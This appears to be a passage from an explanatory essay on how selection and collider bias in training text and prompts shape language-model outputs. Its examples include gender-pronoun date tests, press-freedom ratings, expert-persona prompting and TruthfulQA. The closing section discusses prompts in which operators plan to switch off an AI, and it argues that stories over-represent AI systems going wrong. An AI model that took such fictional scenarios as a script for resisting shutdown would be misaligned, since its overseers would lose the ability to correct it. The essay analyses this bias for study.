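People writing captions mostly added what the instructions named. When the instructions only required longer captions, people mostly wrote more of what they already tended to include. GPT-4 wrote many of the training texts for LLaVA-1.5. About 12% of all the training texts contained counting words, but only about 6% correctly counted something in the picture.

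The evidence that such captions improve a model is weaker. Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect a large set, so they used existing counting questions to make up the same share of the data, 39%. Training LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples raised its counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. The counting data thus added about four points more than ordinary data, but the model remained far behind people. There was no such experiment for positions, negation or time.

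Stating the obvious could also mislead a model. Many of Kravtchenko and Demberg's readers took the remark that John had paid the cashier as a sign that he often didn't. A model that had learned to read this way might take a caption saying there are no elephants in a street as a sign that there often are. Researchers could test this by giving models the 24 stories with and without the obvious remark and comparing their ratings of John's habits with human readers' ratings.

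### Press freedom in 180 countries

Free countries may look worse in the record because people there can publish their complaints. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) suggest that this affects language models. They gave six models the 117 questions that experts answer for Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index, and used the answers to score 180 countries.

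All six models gave most countries lower scores than the experts did. The abstract gives a range of 71% to 93% of countries underrated by each model, but the results section gives 97% for ChatGPT and 96% for Gemini, so the abstract's upper figure is too low. DeepSeek was the closest to the experts, at 71%. The shortfall was larger for freer countries, growing on average by about 0.25 points for each additional point on the index.

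Loaiza and colleagues believe that journalists in free countries document abuses and criticize their governments, while authoritarian governments suppress such reports. Suppose a free country has 10 attacks on press freedom in a year and its newspapers report 8 of them, while a repressive country has 100 and its newspapers report 5. Someone who counted the reports would think the free country had more attacks.

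This is a plausible recording rule, but Loaiza and colleagues didn't examine any training data to check whether the models had learned from such an imbalance. The models still gave freer countries higher scores overall. Their scores rose by about 0.75 points for every point on the index, since the gap widened by 0.25. If the imbalance affected the scores, it weakened their relationship with the index but didn't reverse it.

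The same slope can arise without any imbalance in the text. Suppose a model agrees with the experts on three quarters of the questions and answers the rest without regard to the country, giving an average score of 20 on those. A country that the experts score at 90 then gets 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 20 = 72.5, and one they score at 30 gets 27.5. The model underrates the free country by 17.5 points and the repressive one by 2.5, so the slope of its error against the experts' score is −0.25.

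Errors in the index would have a similar effect. A country the experts rated too generously would seem underrated by the models, and one they rated too harshly would seem overrated. If a quarter of the variance in the index were error, a model that scored every country correctly would show a slope of −0.25. The experts are probably more reliable than that, but their errors may account for some of the slope.

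The differences between the models make compressed scores a better explanation than imbalanced training text for at least one of them. Falcon had the steepest slope, at −0.67, so its scores rose by only a third of a point for each point on the index and barely distinguished between countries. An imbalance in the training text would have to be very strong to flatten Falcon's scores that much, yet affect DeepSeek, whose slope was −0.18, so much less.

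Five of the models also appeared to favor the country where their developer is based. DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above the index. Loaiza and colleagues adjusted for each model's average underrating but not for the slope, so compression alone would make a model seem to favor a home country with a low score, such as China. Compression can't explain why ChatGPT and Gemini favored the United States, which has an above-average score. The researchers suspect that both the training text and post-training contribute, but they tested only finished assistants.

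Researchers could test the hypothesis with an open training corpus by counting the critical reports about each country's press. If the hypothesis is right, models should give lower scores to countries with more of these reports, even among countries that the experts rate equally. Researchers could also ask the same models about something no government has a reason to censor, such as rainfall. If the models underestimated rainfall in wet countries by a similar proportion, differences in who is allowed to complain would not be needed to explain the slope for press freedom.

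## Gender predicted from dates and places: a direct test for collider bias in language models

Countries differ in press freedom, so a model's scores for them mix real differences with any effect of who is free to complain. Sex and date of birth allow a cleaner test because they are almost unrelated in the population. If a language model predicts women more often for later years, it probably did not learn this from a real change in the population.

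Emily McMilin, an independent researcher, ran this test in three papers. McMilin asks the reader to guess the sex of a random person born in 1801, and "man" and "woman" are equally likely to be right. If the person also has a Wikipedia page, "man" is the better guess, though its advantage is smaller for someone born in 2001. A model that has only the recorded text may not distinguish between the two questions.

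### The causal graph and the test sentences

In McMilin's causal graph, gender and date both affect a person's access to resources, and access affects whether the person enters the record. Access is therefore a collider, and everyone in the record has been selected in a way that depends on it. Place can replace date in the graph, because access is more equal in some countries than in others. The date or place also affects the content of the text, and gender affects the pronoun. If the rest of the text gives no clue to gender, the text and pronoun are linked only through selection.

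Each test sentence only places someone at a stage of life in a given year or country, as in "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" or "In Mali, ___ will be an adult". McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, combined ten verb forms with six stages of life to make 60 texts for each year or country. She left out old age because there are often more elderly women than men. She used 30 individual years between 1801 and 2001, and the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked countries for gender equality in the World Economic Forum's 2021 ranking. For each year or country, she separately averaged the probabilities that a model gave to female and male pronouns over the 60 texts.

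BERT and similar models fill in blanks, so she gave them the sentences unchanged. For models that continue a text, such as GPT-3, she put each sentence inside an instruction to supply the missing pronoun, and tried three wordings.

### More women in later years

McMilin (2022) reported the first results in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*. The correlation between the date and the probability of a female pronoun was 0.83 for BERT-large and 0.76 for RoBERTa-large. To estimate a rough upper limit, she trained other models further on about 105,000 Wikipedia biographies, and their correlations were about 0.93. Female pronouns also became more likely as countries rose in the equality ranking, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.72.

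Male pronouns hardly became less likely with later dates (correlations of −0.12 and −0.29). McMilin notes that after 2000 both models became more likely to predict a gendered pronoun of either kind. Some of the rise in "she" may therefore reflect a fall in words like "they" or "it" rather than in "he".

The 2024 paper extended the test to models as recent as GPT-4 Turbo Preview. Most models in the BERT and GPT families showed similar patterns. The effect was weakest in BART and UL2, which were trained on several kinds of prediction task. McMilin suggests that this variety may have protected them, but both models also assigned low probability to all gendered pronouns, which would make any trend look small.

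The models differed in size by a factor of more than 1,000, but size had little influence on the strength of the effect. We would expect this if the correlation is in the training text, because larger models would learn it too. Post-training appeared to matter more, but that comparison is not well controlled because OpenAI may have changed other things between the versions tested.

### Why the effect depends on the sentence

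McMilin uses simulated data to explain when the artifact should appear. Gender (G) and date (W) are independent, normally distributed numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 5. A case enters the dataset only if W + G, plus a little noise, is above 20. She says about 5% of cases are selected, though her equations give just under 4%.

The model has to predict the pronoun, Y, from the text, X. When the text doesn't specify gender, X is W plus noise and Y is G plus noise. When the text specifies gender, X also contains G, and Y depends directly on X. Her equations imply the following correlations between X and Y.

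| | All cases | Selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Text leaves gender open | 0 | −0.66 |
| Text settles gender | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The false correlation is negative because selection depends on a sum, as it did with the earlier cutoffs. When gender is settled, selection weakens the correlation slightly, but X still predicts Y because the two are really related.

The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but it is not evidence about language models. In the open case, X is almost a copy of W and Y is almost a copy of G, so any correlation that selection created between W and G was bound to appear between X and Y.

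McMilin took sentences about two people and added dates from 1901 to 2016. The table gives the change in predicted pronouns between early and late dates, in percentage points. GPT-3.5 SFT is a version of GPT-3.5 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers.

| Sentence | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3.5 SFT |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor told the man that ___ would be on vacation next week. | 14.0 | 2.5 |
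| The doctor told the woman that ___ would be on vacation next week. | 18.8 | 19.0 |
| The doctor told the patient that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination. | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination. | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The doctor told the woman that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination. | 0.5 | 0.0 |

In the first two sentences the pronoun refers to the doctor, so the patient's sex doesn't determine the pronoun, and the date still affects the models' predictions. In the last two it refers to the patient, whose sex is known, and the date has almost no effect. The models were therefore not just reacting to the presence of "man" or "woman".

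### A warning light for open questions

The recoverability theorems rule out correcting the pronoun predictions from the selected text alone, so McMilin instead used the artifact as a warning that a sentence leaves gender open. Her method flags a sentence if changing the date shifts the predicted probability of a pronoun by more than half a percentage point. She tested it on 480 sentences about 60 occupations and on 144 simpler sentences that mention only one person. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of open sentences flagged and the share of sentences that settle gender not flagged, so guessing gives 50%.

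| | Two people | One person |
|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 63% | 50% |
| RoBERTa-large | 84% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 SFT | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 RLHF | 73% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 70% | 86% |

RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a form of post-training that uses people's ratings of answers. Four models reached 84% or more on at least one set, but only GPT-3.5 SFT did so on both. GPT-4 gave no false alarms but missed about three quarters of the open sentences.

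RoBERTa-large had the opposite problem with the simpler sentences. Its gender predictions changed with the date in 61% of the sentences that specified gender, such as "The female engineer said that ___ would need more time to complete the project". A half-point change is small, but the artifact evidently doesn't always disappear when it should.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Comparing sentences that leave gender open with sentences that specify it gives little evidence about where the correlation came from. If women really had been rarer in 1801, a good predictor would still use the date when gender was open and ignore it when gender was specified. The stable sex ratio and the direction of the trend, which matches what we'd expect from historical writing, suggest that the correlation comes from the written record.

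McMilin assumed her causal graph and did not change any training data. The graph also isn't enough to produce a correlation between date and sex. Suppose writers mention one man in 1,000 and one woman in 5,000, whatever the period. The text then has five men for every woman in both 1850 and 1990, so the date doesn't help predict sex. Even if writers mentioned everyone ten times as often in 1990, the ratio would stay the same, because the effects of date and sex on being mentioned would multiply. A correlation appears only if the ratio changes, for example if writers in 1990 mentioned one woman in 2,000 but still one man in 1,000. A constant ratio is a fairly natural exception to McMilin's claim that selection creates a dependence in all but trivial special cases.

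The gap did change on Wikipedia, where women make up a larger share of the people born after 1900. This change in who gets mentioned is therefore enough to explain the result. A model could learn the link between date and gender from how often "she" and "he" appear near each date, without representing access to resources. This would still be collider bias, since period and sex both affect who gets mentioned, but the test can't show why writers left women out.

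Some of the trend may come from changes in pronoun use rather than from selection of people. Writers used to say "he" for a person of unknown sex much more often than they do now. If older texts mention older dates, this habit alone would make "he" more likely to follow an early year in the text, even if the texts described equal numbers of men and women.

The results for countries are harder to interpret. Saudi Arabia, one of the twenty, has many more men than women, largely because of migrant workers, so a lower probability of "she" there is partly correct. The bottom ten also include Syria, Yemen, Iraq and Afghanistan. Much English text about these countries concerns wars, and most soldiers are men. This is also a recording rule, but it depends more on which events foreign journalists cover than on women's access to resources.

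In other tasks, dates can be real evidence about gender. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024) found that adding a birth year helped some models predict gender from a first name, which makes sense because parents give some names to boys in one generation and girls in another. McMilin's sentences avoid this problem by not naming anyone.

Her only comparison between models with different training text uses the names of Reddit forums. RoBERTa's training text, unlike BERT's, included web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When she ordered the forums by their share of female commenters, the correlation with female pronouns was 0.34 for RoBERTa-large and 0.05 for BERT-large. This fits her explanation, but the two models differ in other ways, and forum names such as "nfl" are not gender-neutral. BERT may also never have learned what some of the names refer to.

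A better check would be to count how often "she" and "he" occur near each year in an open training corpus, then see whether a model's predictions follow the counts. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) took a similar approach, using word counts from one such corpus, the Pile, to exclude test sentences whose words often occur with one gender.

### Pronouns in newer models

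No one appears to have published a repeat of the date and place tests on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent study is *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026). The study had five models, including GPT OSS 20B and Gemma 3, choose "she" or "he" for sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair". Some of these sentences came after another that gave the customer's sex, which is no clue to the mechanic's.

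The models nevertheless tended to repeat the customer's gender. Without the extra sentence, four of the five models' choices correlated with people's stereotypes about the roles, but adding it weakened or removed the correlation. Unrelated sentences with no pronouns also shifted the choices, though generally by less.

This is a problem for McMilin's warning light. If almost any irrelevant text can shift the prediction for an open pronoun, a difference between two dates may not come from a learned link between date and gender. Comparing the effect of a date with that of an unrelated phrase would help to distinguish such a link from general instability. But general instability is a poor explanation for her main result, because it gives no reason for "she" to become steadily more likely over two centuries.

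### Experiments that change the training text

To show that a correlation in the record causes one in a model, researchers have to change the record and train the model again. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models, describes such an experiment. The researchers repeated the last 7% of training with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. Models of all four sizes became less likely to match pronouns with stereotypical occupations. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favoring the stereotype to favoring its opposite.

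This shows that even a late change in the text can alter what a model associates with a pronoun. But the intervention changes how common each pronoun is regardless of occupation, so it tests the effect of wrong frequencies more than of false dependence.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, changed the training text of OLMo 2, another open model, more selectively. They found occupations for which the model handled the stereotypical pronoun better, then swapped that pronoun for the other one in documents that mentioned the occupation. After brief retraining, the gap between the two pronouns narrowed in both model sizes, for occupations associated with men and with women.

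The same researchers tested how models learn facts such as the capital of France. Removing documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as France and Paris, made the model less accurate, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what it would get by always giving the most common answer. Accuracy fell to that level only when they removed every document that mentioned either part, which was up to 44% of the text. A model might similarly link dates with gender through documents that don't mention both, so removing the sentences that do might not remove the association.

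Reweighting is closer to a recording rule, since it changes how much each example counts but not its wording. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, reweighted training data for two tasks, one of them recognizing duplicate questions. This reduced thousands of false correlations between single words and the right answer. The trained models still showed the biases, and some biases involving pairs of words got worse. A curator who balanced how often "he" and "she" occur with each year might likewise leave the correlation in place for longer phrases.

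### Quality filters

Companies that train language models add their own recording rule when they filter web pages for quality. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. It scores a page by how much more its wording resembles that of Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit than that of random web pages. They applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers.

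The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after adjustment for style and length. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

If such effects add, the filter creates a false correlation between topic and style. Suppose half of the articles on each topic use "I" or "you", and a curator keeps each article with probability equal to its score. If food articles without these words score 20%, the other scores follow from the estimates above.

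| | Kept without "I" or "you" | Kept with "I" or "you" | Share of kept articles with "I" or "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 20% | 15% | 43% |
| Politics | 55% | 50% | 48% |

The selection factor is about 1.2, so a model trained on the kept articles would learn that political writing is slightly more personal than food writing. The regression assumed that the effects add, so the estimates don't prove that they do.

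*AboutMe* (2024) has better evidence that filters act on several traits jointly. It compared ten quality and language filters on websites whose owners had described themselves. A GPT-3-style filter set to keep only the top 10% of pages kept 38% of those by news correspondents. The same filter removed 33% of pages by home inspectors when it was set to remove only the bottom 10%. Topic often affected filtering more than where the owner lived or whether the owner was a person or an organization.

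Pages that used more of an occupation's own vocabulary generally scored higher if the filter already favored the occupation. For the least favored occupations, the same style made no difference or lowered the score. A single multiplying factor for style can't raise the score in some occupations and lower it in others, so these filters probably create false correlations between occupation and style. The study measured what the filters would remove but did not train models on the filtered data.

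### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to apply a joint selection rule to otherwise unchanged documents and then measure the correlation a model learns. Researchers could write short biographies in the same format for a much larger version of the earlier invented population, then train copies of one model on two selections. The first selection would follow the earlier rule, which leaves skill and connections at 10% each but makes 20% of the skilled well connected, compared with 9% of the unskilled. The second would be a random 39.5% of everyone, in which 10% of both the skilled and the unskilled are well connected.

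Both selections have the same size and the same share of people with each trait, so any consistent difference between the models would come from the joint selection. Each selection needs several trained copies of the model, because Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated training on identical text. A third selection, in which the traits' effects on the chance of inclusion multiply, should produce no correlation between the traits, even if it makes both far more common.

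The same design would work for McMilin's question. Researchers could take an open corpus and remove passages about women until the ratio of women to men was the same in every period. For a control corpus, they would remove the same number of passages about women regardless of date. If "she" still became more likely with later dates in a model trained on the control corpus, but not in one trained on the balanced corpus, the mix of people in the record would be the cause. If the trend appeared in both models, the next explanations to test would be the old habit of writing "he" for anyone and the indirect associations left in the text.

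## Prompts that claim expertise, accuracy or truthfulness

Most people who use a language model can't change its training text, but they can change the prompt. A text predictor continues a prompt the way documents containing such text would. If the prompt begins "The following answer is by a leading cardiologist", the model should write what usually follows a sentence like that. People use such prompts hoping for a more accurate answer than average, but whether they get one depends on who writes such sentences.

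### When a claim of expertise selects worse documents

Suppose 1,000 documents answer medical questions. Reliable authors wrote 200 of them, and 90% of those are accurate. Other authors wrote the remaining 800, of which 70% are accurate. Overall, 740 of the 1,000 documents (74%) are accurate. The table shows what happens if only some authors announce that they are experts.

| Reliable authors who announce expertise | Others who do | Documents with an announcement | Share accurate |
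|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10 + 80 = 90 | 72% |
| 20% | 2% | 40 + 16 = 56 | 84% |

In the first row, a model that imitated these documents perfectly would give slightly worse answers after an announcement of expertise than without one.

Bayes' rule explains the difference. The odds that a reliable author wrote a document start at 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. An announcement multiplies those odds by the rate at which reliable authors make announcements, divided by the rate for other authors. In the first row that ratio is one half, so the odds fall to 1 to 8. In the second row it is 10, so they rise to 10 to 4. The prompt helps only if reliable authors announce their expertise more often than others do, and because of markedness, they may not. A cardiology journal doesn't need to say that its authors know about hearts, while someone selling a miracle supplement may mention his credentials repeatedly.

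An announcement of expertise can also create collider bias. Suppose that half of the reliable authors and half of the others have something to sell, so selling is unrelated to reliability. Among reliable authors, 6% of sellers and 4% of non-sellers announce their expertise. Among the others, 19% of sellers and 1% of non-sellers do. These rates average to the 5% and 10% in the first row. Sellers then wrote 82 of the 90 documents with an announcement, and 71% of those 82 are accurate. Non-sellers wrote the other 8, and 80% of those are accurate. Knowing that an author sells nothing doesn't help predict accuracy across all documents, but it does help among those that announce expertise. A prompt that claims expertise and also reads like the work of someone with nothing to sell could do better than a prompt with either feature alone.

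### GPT-3 and Professor Smith

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The paper tests several prompts on the largest version of GPT-3, an early text predictor. The default prompt contained six trivia questions with answers. Another introduced a Professor Smith, who was told to research each answer carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. A third gave examples of a conspiracy theorist's answers.

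| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| No prompt | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| Online chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

A prompt featuring Professor Smith nearly tripled the share of GPT-3's answers counted as true, raising it by 37.7 percentage points over the default prompt. Lin and colleagues counted "I have no comment" as true because it asserts nothing false. Answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3.2 points, and GPT-3 gave more of them with no prompt at all. A person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access was truthful 94% of the time, and both truthful and informative 87%.

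The prompt still had a benefit. The share of answers that were informative but false fell from about 79% to 42%, which matters if a false answer does more harm than no answer. Among informative answers, the share that were true rose from 19% to 34%. That increase may mean that GPT-3 gave better answers, or only that it declined to comment on the questions it would have got wrong.

The choice of questions also made the default prompt look worse. The researchers chose 437 of the 817 questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 with the default prompt and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the Professor Smith prompt led the default by 31 points in average truth score, compared with 38 on the full set.

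The conspiracy theorist prompt is clearer evidence than Professor Smith's that a prompt can select a kind of document. With just three sample answers in that prompt, GPT-3 gave two fifths fewer answers that were both true and informative. Professor Smith's prompt combined a title, advice about myths and permission not to answer, so we can't tell from the experiment what effect the title had on its own.

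### Expert roles and factual questions

Later experiments gave models a role, often called a persona, with sentences such as "You are a lawyer". In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on nine models from four families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models answered 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to medicine. Compared with having no role, most roles made no significant difference to accuracy, some lowered it, and none significantly raised it. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than others. Telling a model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than giving it a role.

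Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found somewhat better results for expert roles. They tested nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best, with accuracy that rose in 37% of the tasks and fell in none when it had the role of an expert in roughly the right specialty. Very narrow specialties lowered Gemma-2-27B's accuracy in 22% of the tasks, twice as many as they improved.

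Irrelevant details sometimes had a larger effect than expertise. Giving a model a name or a favorite color lowered accuracy by up to almost 30 percentage points. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reported the worst result among 12 names or six colors, which exaggerates the typical effect, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large on hundreds of questions. The drop would make sense if a prompt mostly indicates what kind of text to produce, because text that mentions someone's favorite color rarely contains answers to a mathematics exam.

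In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert personas lowered accuracy. In their main MMLU comparison, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the description puts the model into a mode for following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts.

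Llama-3.1-8B's score fell much further, from 68.4% to 46.3%. On social science questions it dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had trouble recalling facts should still do about as well as guessing, so the model probably stopped giving its answers in a form the scoring program could read, or began to favor one letter. Part of the measured drop may therefore come from the format of the answers rather than their content.

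These three studies disagree about whether an expert role slightly helps or slightly harms factual accuracy, even though they used some of the same models. The differences may come from the length of the role description or how each study extracted the answers. None supports the large improvement that a user might expect from adding "You are an expert".

### Answers that sound more expert

Expert roles have a clearer effect on how answers are written. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four kinds of prompt, using 38 expert roles and 1,140 questions in six fields. A language model judged the answers. The roles made answers seem more expert and better structured, but less readable and less direct, though the overall differences were small. An answer that seems expert can still be wrong. Expert roles did best on requests for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology,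 while ordinary prompts often did better on requests to explain a concept.

Hu and his co-authors found a similar division on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests for which another model scores the answers from 1 to 10. Expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. These changes are uncertain because many of the paper's error margins for single categories are about half a point. A persona described as a safety monitor had a larger effect, raising the share of harmful requests that a model refused in one test from 53.2% to 70.9%.

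*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied roles that real users had given to chatbots. The researchers wrote each request with and without the role, and added the same precise instructions to both versions, such as a word count or a closing phrase. A program checked whether the answers followed those instructions, and a language model scored the rest with checklists that didn't mention the role. The table shows, for five of the eight models, the change in percentage points when the request included the role. A negative number for unsupported details means that the answers with the role contained more of them.

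| | Expert depth | Avoiding unsupported details | Following exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −0.8 | −30.1 |

One request was for computer code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. When the user added "as a data scientist", the answer changed from a generic outline to specific methods and included a warning that the usual treatment with fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. The gain in depth from adding an expert role was largest in the Qwen models and absent in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

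The loss in following instructions is the most reliable result, because it appeared in all eight models and didn't depend on a language model's judgment. A plausible explanation, which the study can't confirm, is that the role moved the model towards documents that real experts write. A cardiologist's guidelines, for example, rarely avoid commas or end with a set phrase.

Most models gave slightly more unsupported details, such as invented-sounding statistics and institutions, when they were given a role. Ji and colleagues found that this was largely because answers with a role were more elaborate, and the effect disappeared when they adjusted for length. They didn't check whether the details were false. Language models from different companies gave conflicting judgments about whether roles made the answers more correct, so the study doesn't settle whether roles improve accuracy.

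### Labels that authors don't write themselves

Anyone can claim to be an expert, but getting an article onto a medical journal's website is harder. A web address can therefore be better evidence of reliability than a claim in the text. Developers can put the address before each document during training, so the model learns what kind of text goes with each address. If the 200 reliable documents in the earlier example were all on one website, a prompt with that site's address would select documents that are 90% accurate.

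Such a label shows where a text came from, not whether it is true. If every article on a site repeats the same myth, a model trained on them will learn to repeat the myth after that site's address. A label improves accuracy only if it accompanied accurate text in training and the person writing the prompt knows which label to use.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put web addresses before training documents, then left them out in the last part of training so that the models would also work without them. This made training up to 33% faster. Adding suitable labels to prompts further improved the models' test performance and reduced harmful output. The researchers trained each model only once, though they give reasons to think that chance had little effect on the results. They didn't study how post-training would change the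 labels' effect.

Labels can also make a model perform worse. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial text that followed known rules. With a short prompt, models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at working out which hidden rules applied, but with a longer prompt they did about as well. A model that usually sees a label gets less practice at recognizing a source from its text, which would matter to a user who asks one short question without a label.

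*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a model may learn which sources to rely on without anyone rating them. Suppose that statements with one mark before them help to predict later text, and statements with another mark don't. Training then rewards the model for using the first kind and ignoring the second. A model could therefore learn to use signs of reliability that are consistent in its training text. A claim to be reliable in a prompt need not have the same effect, because unreliable authors can make that claim too.

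### Asking for success also selects luck

A user can prompt for a good outcome instead of a good author, for example by asking for the strategy of an investor who became very rich. Skill and luck both affect who becomes rich, so wealth is a collider. Very rich investors will include many who took large risks that happened to pay off.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster et al., 2022) identified this problem in computer agents trained on past episodes. Such an agent learns to predict which action someone took, given the situation and the episode's total reward. When a user asks for a high reward, the agent does what people did in the episodes that ended with one.

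Suppose the training data has 1,000 episodes. In 500, someone took a job that always pays $50. In the other 500, someone bought a lottery ticket that has a 10% chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing. About 50 episodes ended with $100, and in all of them the person had bought a ticket. An agent asked for $100 will therefore always buy a ticket and earn $10 on average. If the user asked for $50 instead, the agent would take the job and earn $50.

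The agent's training data is complete, so the bias comes from the request for $100, which selects the lucky episodes. Written advice may have both this selection bias and missing records, since investors who lost everything are less likely to write a book about their strategy.

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, groups past episodes so that the groups don't depend on luck, and lets the user ask for a group's average reward. In the example, it would compare $50 for the job with $10 for the ticket. In their tests with random outcomes, it did much better than agents conditioned on the reward itself. They warn that it may fail if the agent can't learn a reasonably good model of its environment.

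Researchers can make the same mistake in experiments on personas. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly when they chose the best role for each question after seeing which roles had led to the right answer. But ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time, so choosing from 162 roles this way would raise accuracy even if no role helped. When the researchers tried to predict the best role in advance, they often did no better than choosing at random.

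*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) had more success. For each new question, its method found a similar question with a known answer and used personas that had worked there. It beat the best single persona on most of the tests, by about 25% on a set of reasoning puzzles and 10% on difficult science questions. The method chose personas without seeing the answer to the new question, so the gain didn't come just from picking whichever ones happened to get it right. The gain still doesn't show that the personas added expertise, because choosing among other varied prompts in the same way might have worked as well.

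### How post-training changes the prompt's effect

In a chat assistant, the prompt "You are a cardiologist" works more like a request than like the first line of a document. Its effect therefore depends on the examples and feedback used in post-training, as well as on who on the web claims to be a cardiologist.

If post-training already makes a model write like reliable authors, a claim of expertise has little further effect. Suppose post-training raises the share of reliable documents in the earlier example from 20% to 95%, so that accuracy without any claim is 89%. A claim ten times as common among reliable authors would raise accuracy to 89.9%, and one half as common among them would lower it to 88.1%. In the original example, the same two claims changed accuracy by about 10 and 2 points. This could be one reason expert roles have so little effect on factual accuracy in finished assistants,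 though none of the persona experiments tested it.

Hu and colleagues report some evidence that training affects how models respond to personas. Adding a persona reduced MMLU accuracy more, and improved refusal of harmful requests more, in models that developers had optimized more for system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. However, these models also differed in their training text and design.

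Two of the models that Hu and his co-authors tested had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to work through problems at length. For one of these, R1-Llama-8B, the score on reasoning questions rose from 5.35 without a persona to 6.24 with an average persona and 6.35 with the matching expert. Adding a persona therefore produced nearly all of the gain, and using the matching expert added little more. Hu and his co-authors think the longer prompt led the model to produce more of the reasoning it had learned.

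Researchers could test the effect of post-training by giving one model the same prompts before and after it. They would need three versions of each question: one with an expert role, one with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and one with neither. If the expert role improved accuracy only before post-training, then post-training probably made the claim of expertise redundant. If the irrelevant sentence improved accuracy just as much, the claim would not be the reason for the improvement.

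Developers can also train a model to answer as if a prompt were always there. Lin and colleagues describe an Anthropic model trained this way with a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, larger versions were less truthful on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, as with GPT-3, but with it the largest versions became more truthful again, even when the user's prompt made no claim about honesty.

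## Stories, incident reports and simulated AI scenarios

A prompt can describe a situation instead of claiming expertise. For example, it might say that an AI system's operators plan to switch it off, then ask what the system does next. The answer may then depend on who writes about such situations and why, since novelists write about AI when they have a plot for it and journalists write about it when something has gone wrong.

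### What stories and incident reports keep

Novelists tend to include details that matter to the plot, so when a novel mentions a letter hidden in a desk drawer, someone will probably find it later, even though most letters in real drawers just stay there.

A plot about AI usually needs both a powerful system and some trouble. Suppose writers have 1,000 ideas for stories about AI, of which half involve a powerful system and, independently, half involve a system that goes wrong.

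| | Ideas | Share published | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, goes wrong | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Powerful, works well | 250 | 4% | 10 |
| Weak, goes wrong | 250 | 8% | 20 |
| Weak, works well | 250 | 4% | 10 |

In the published stories, 91% of the powerful systems go wrong (100 of 110), compared with 67% of the weak ones (20 of 30). The selection factor is 5. The false correlation is positive because a good plot needs both traits, as with the directory of prize-winning painters. Publishers could make the same choices whether real AI systems were safe or dangerous, so the correlation in fiction isn't evidence of either.

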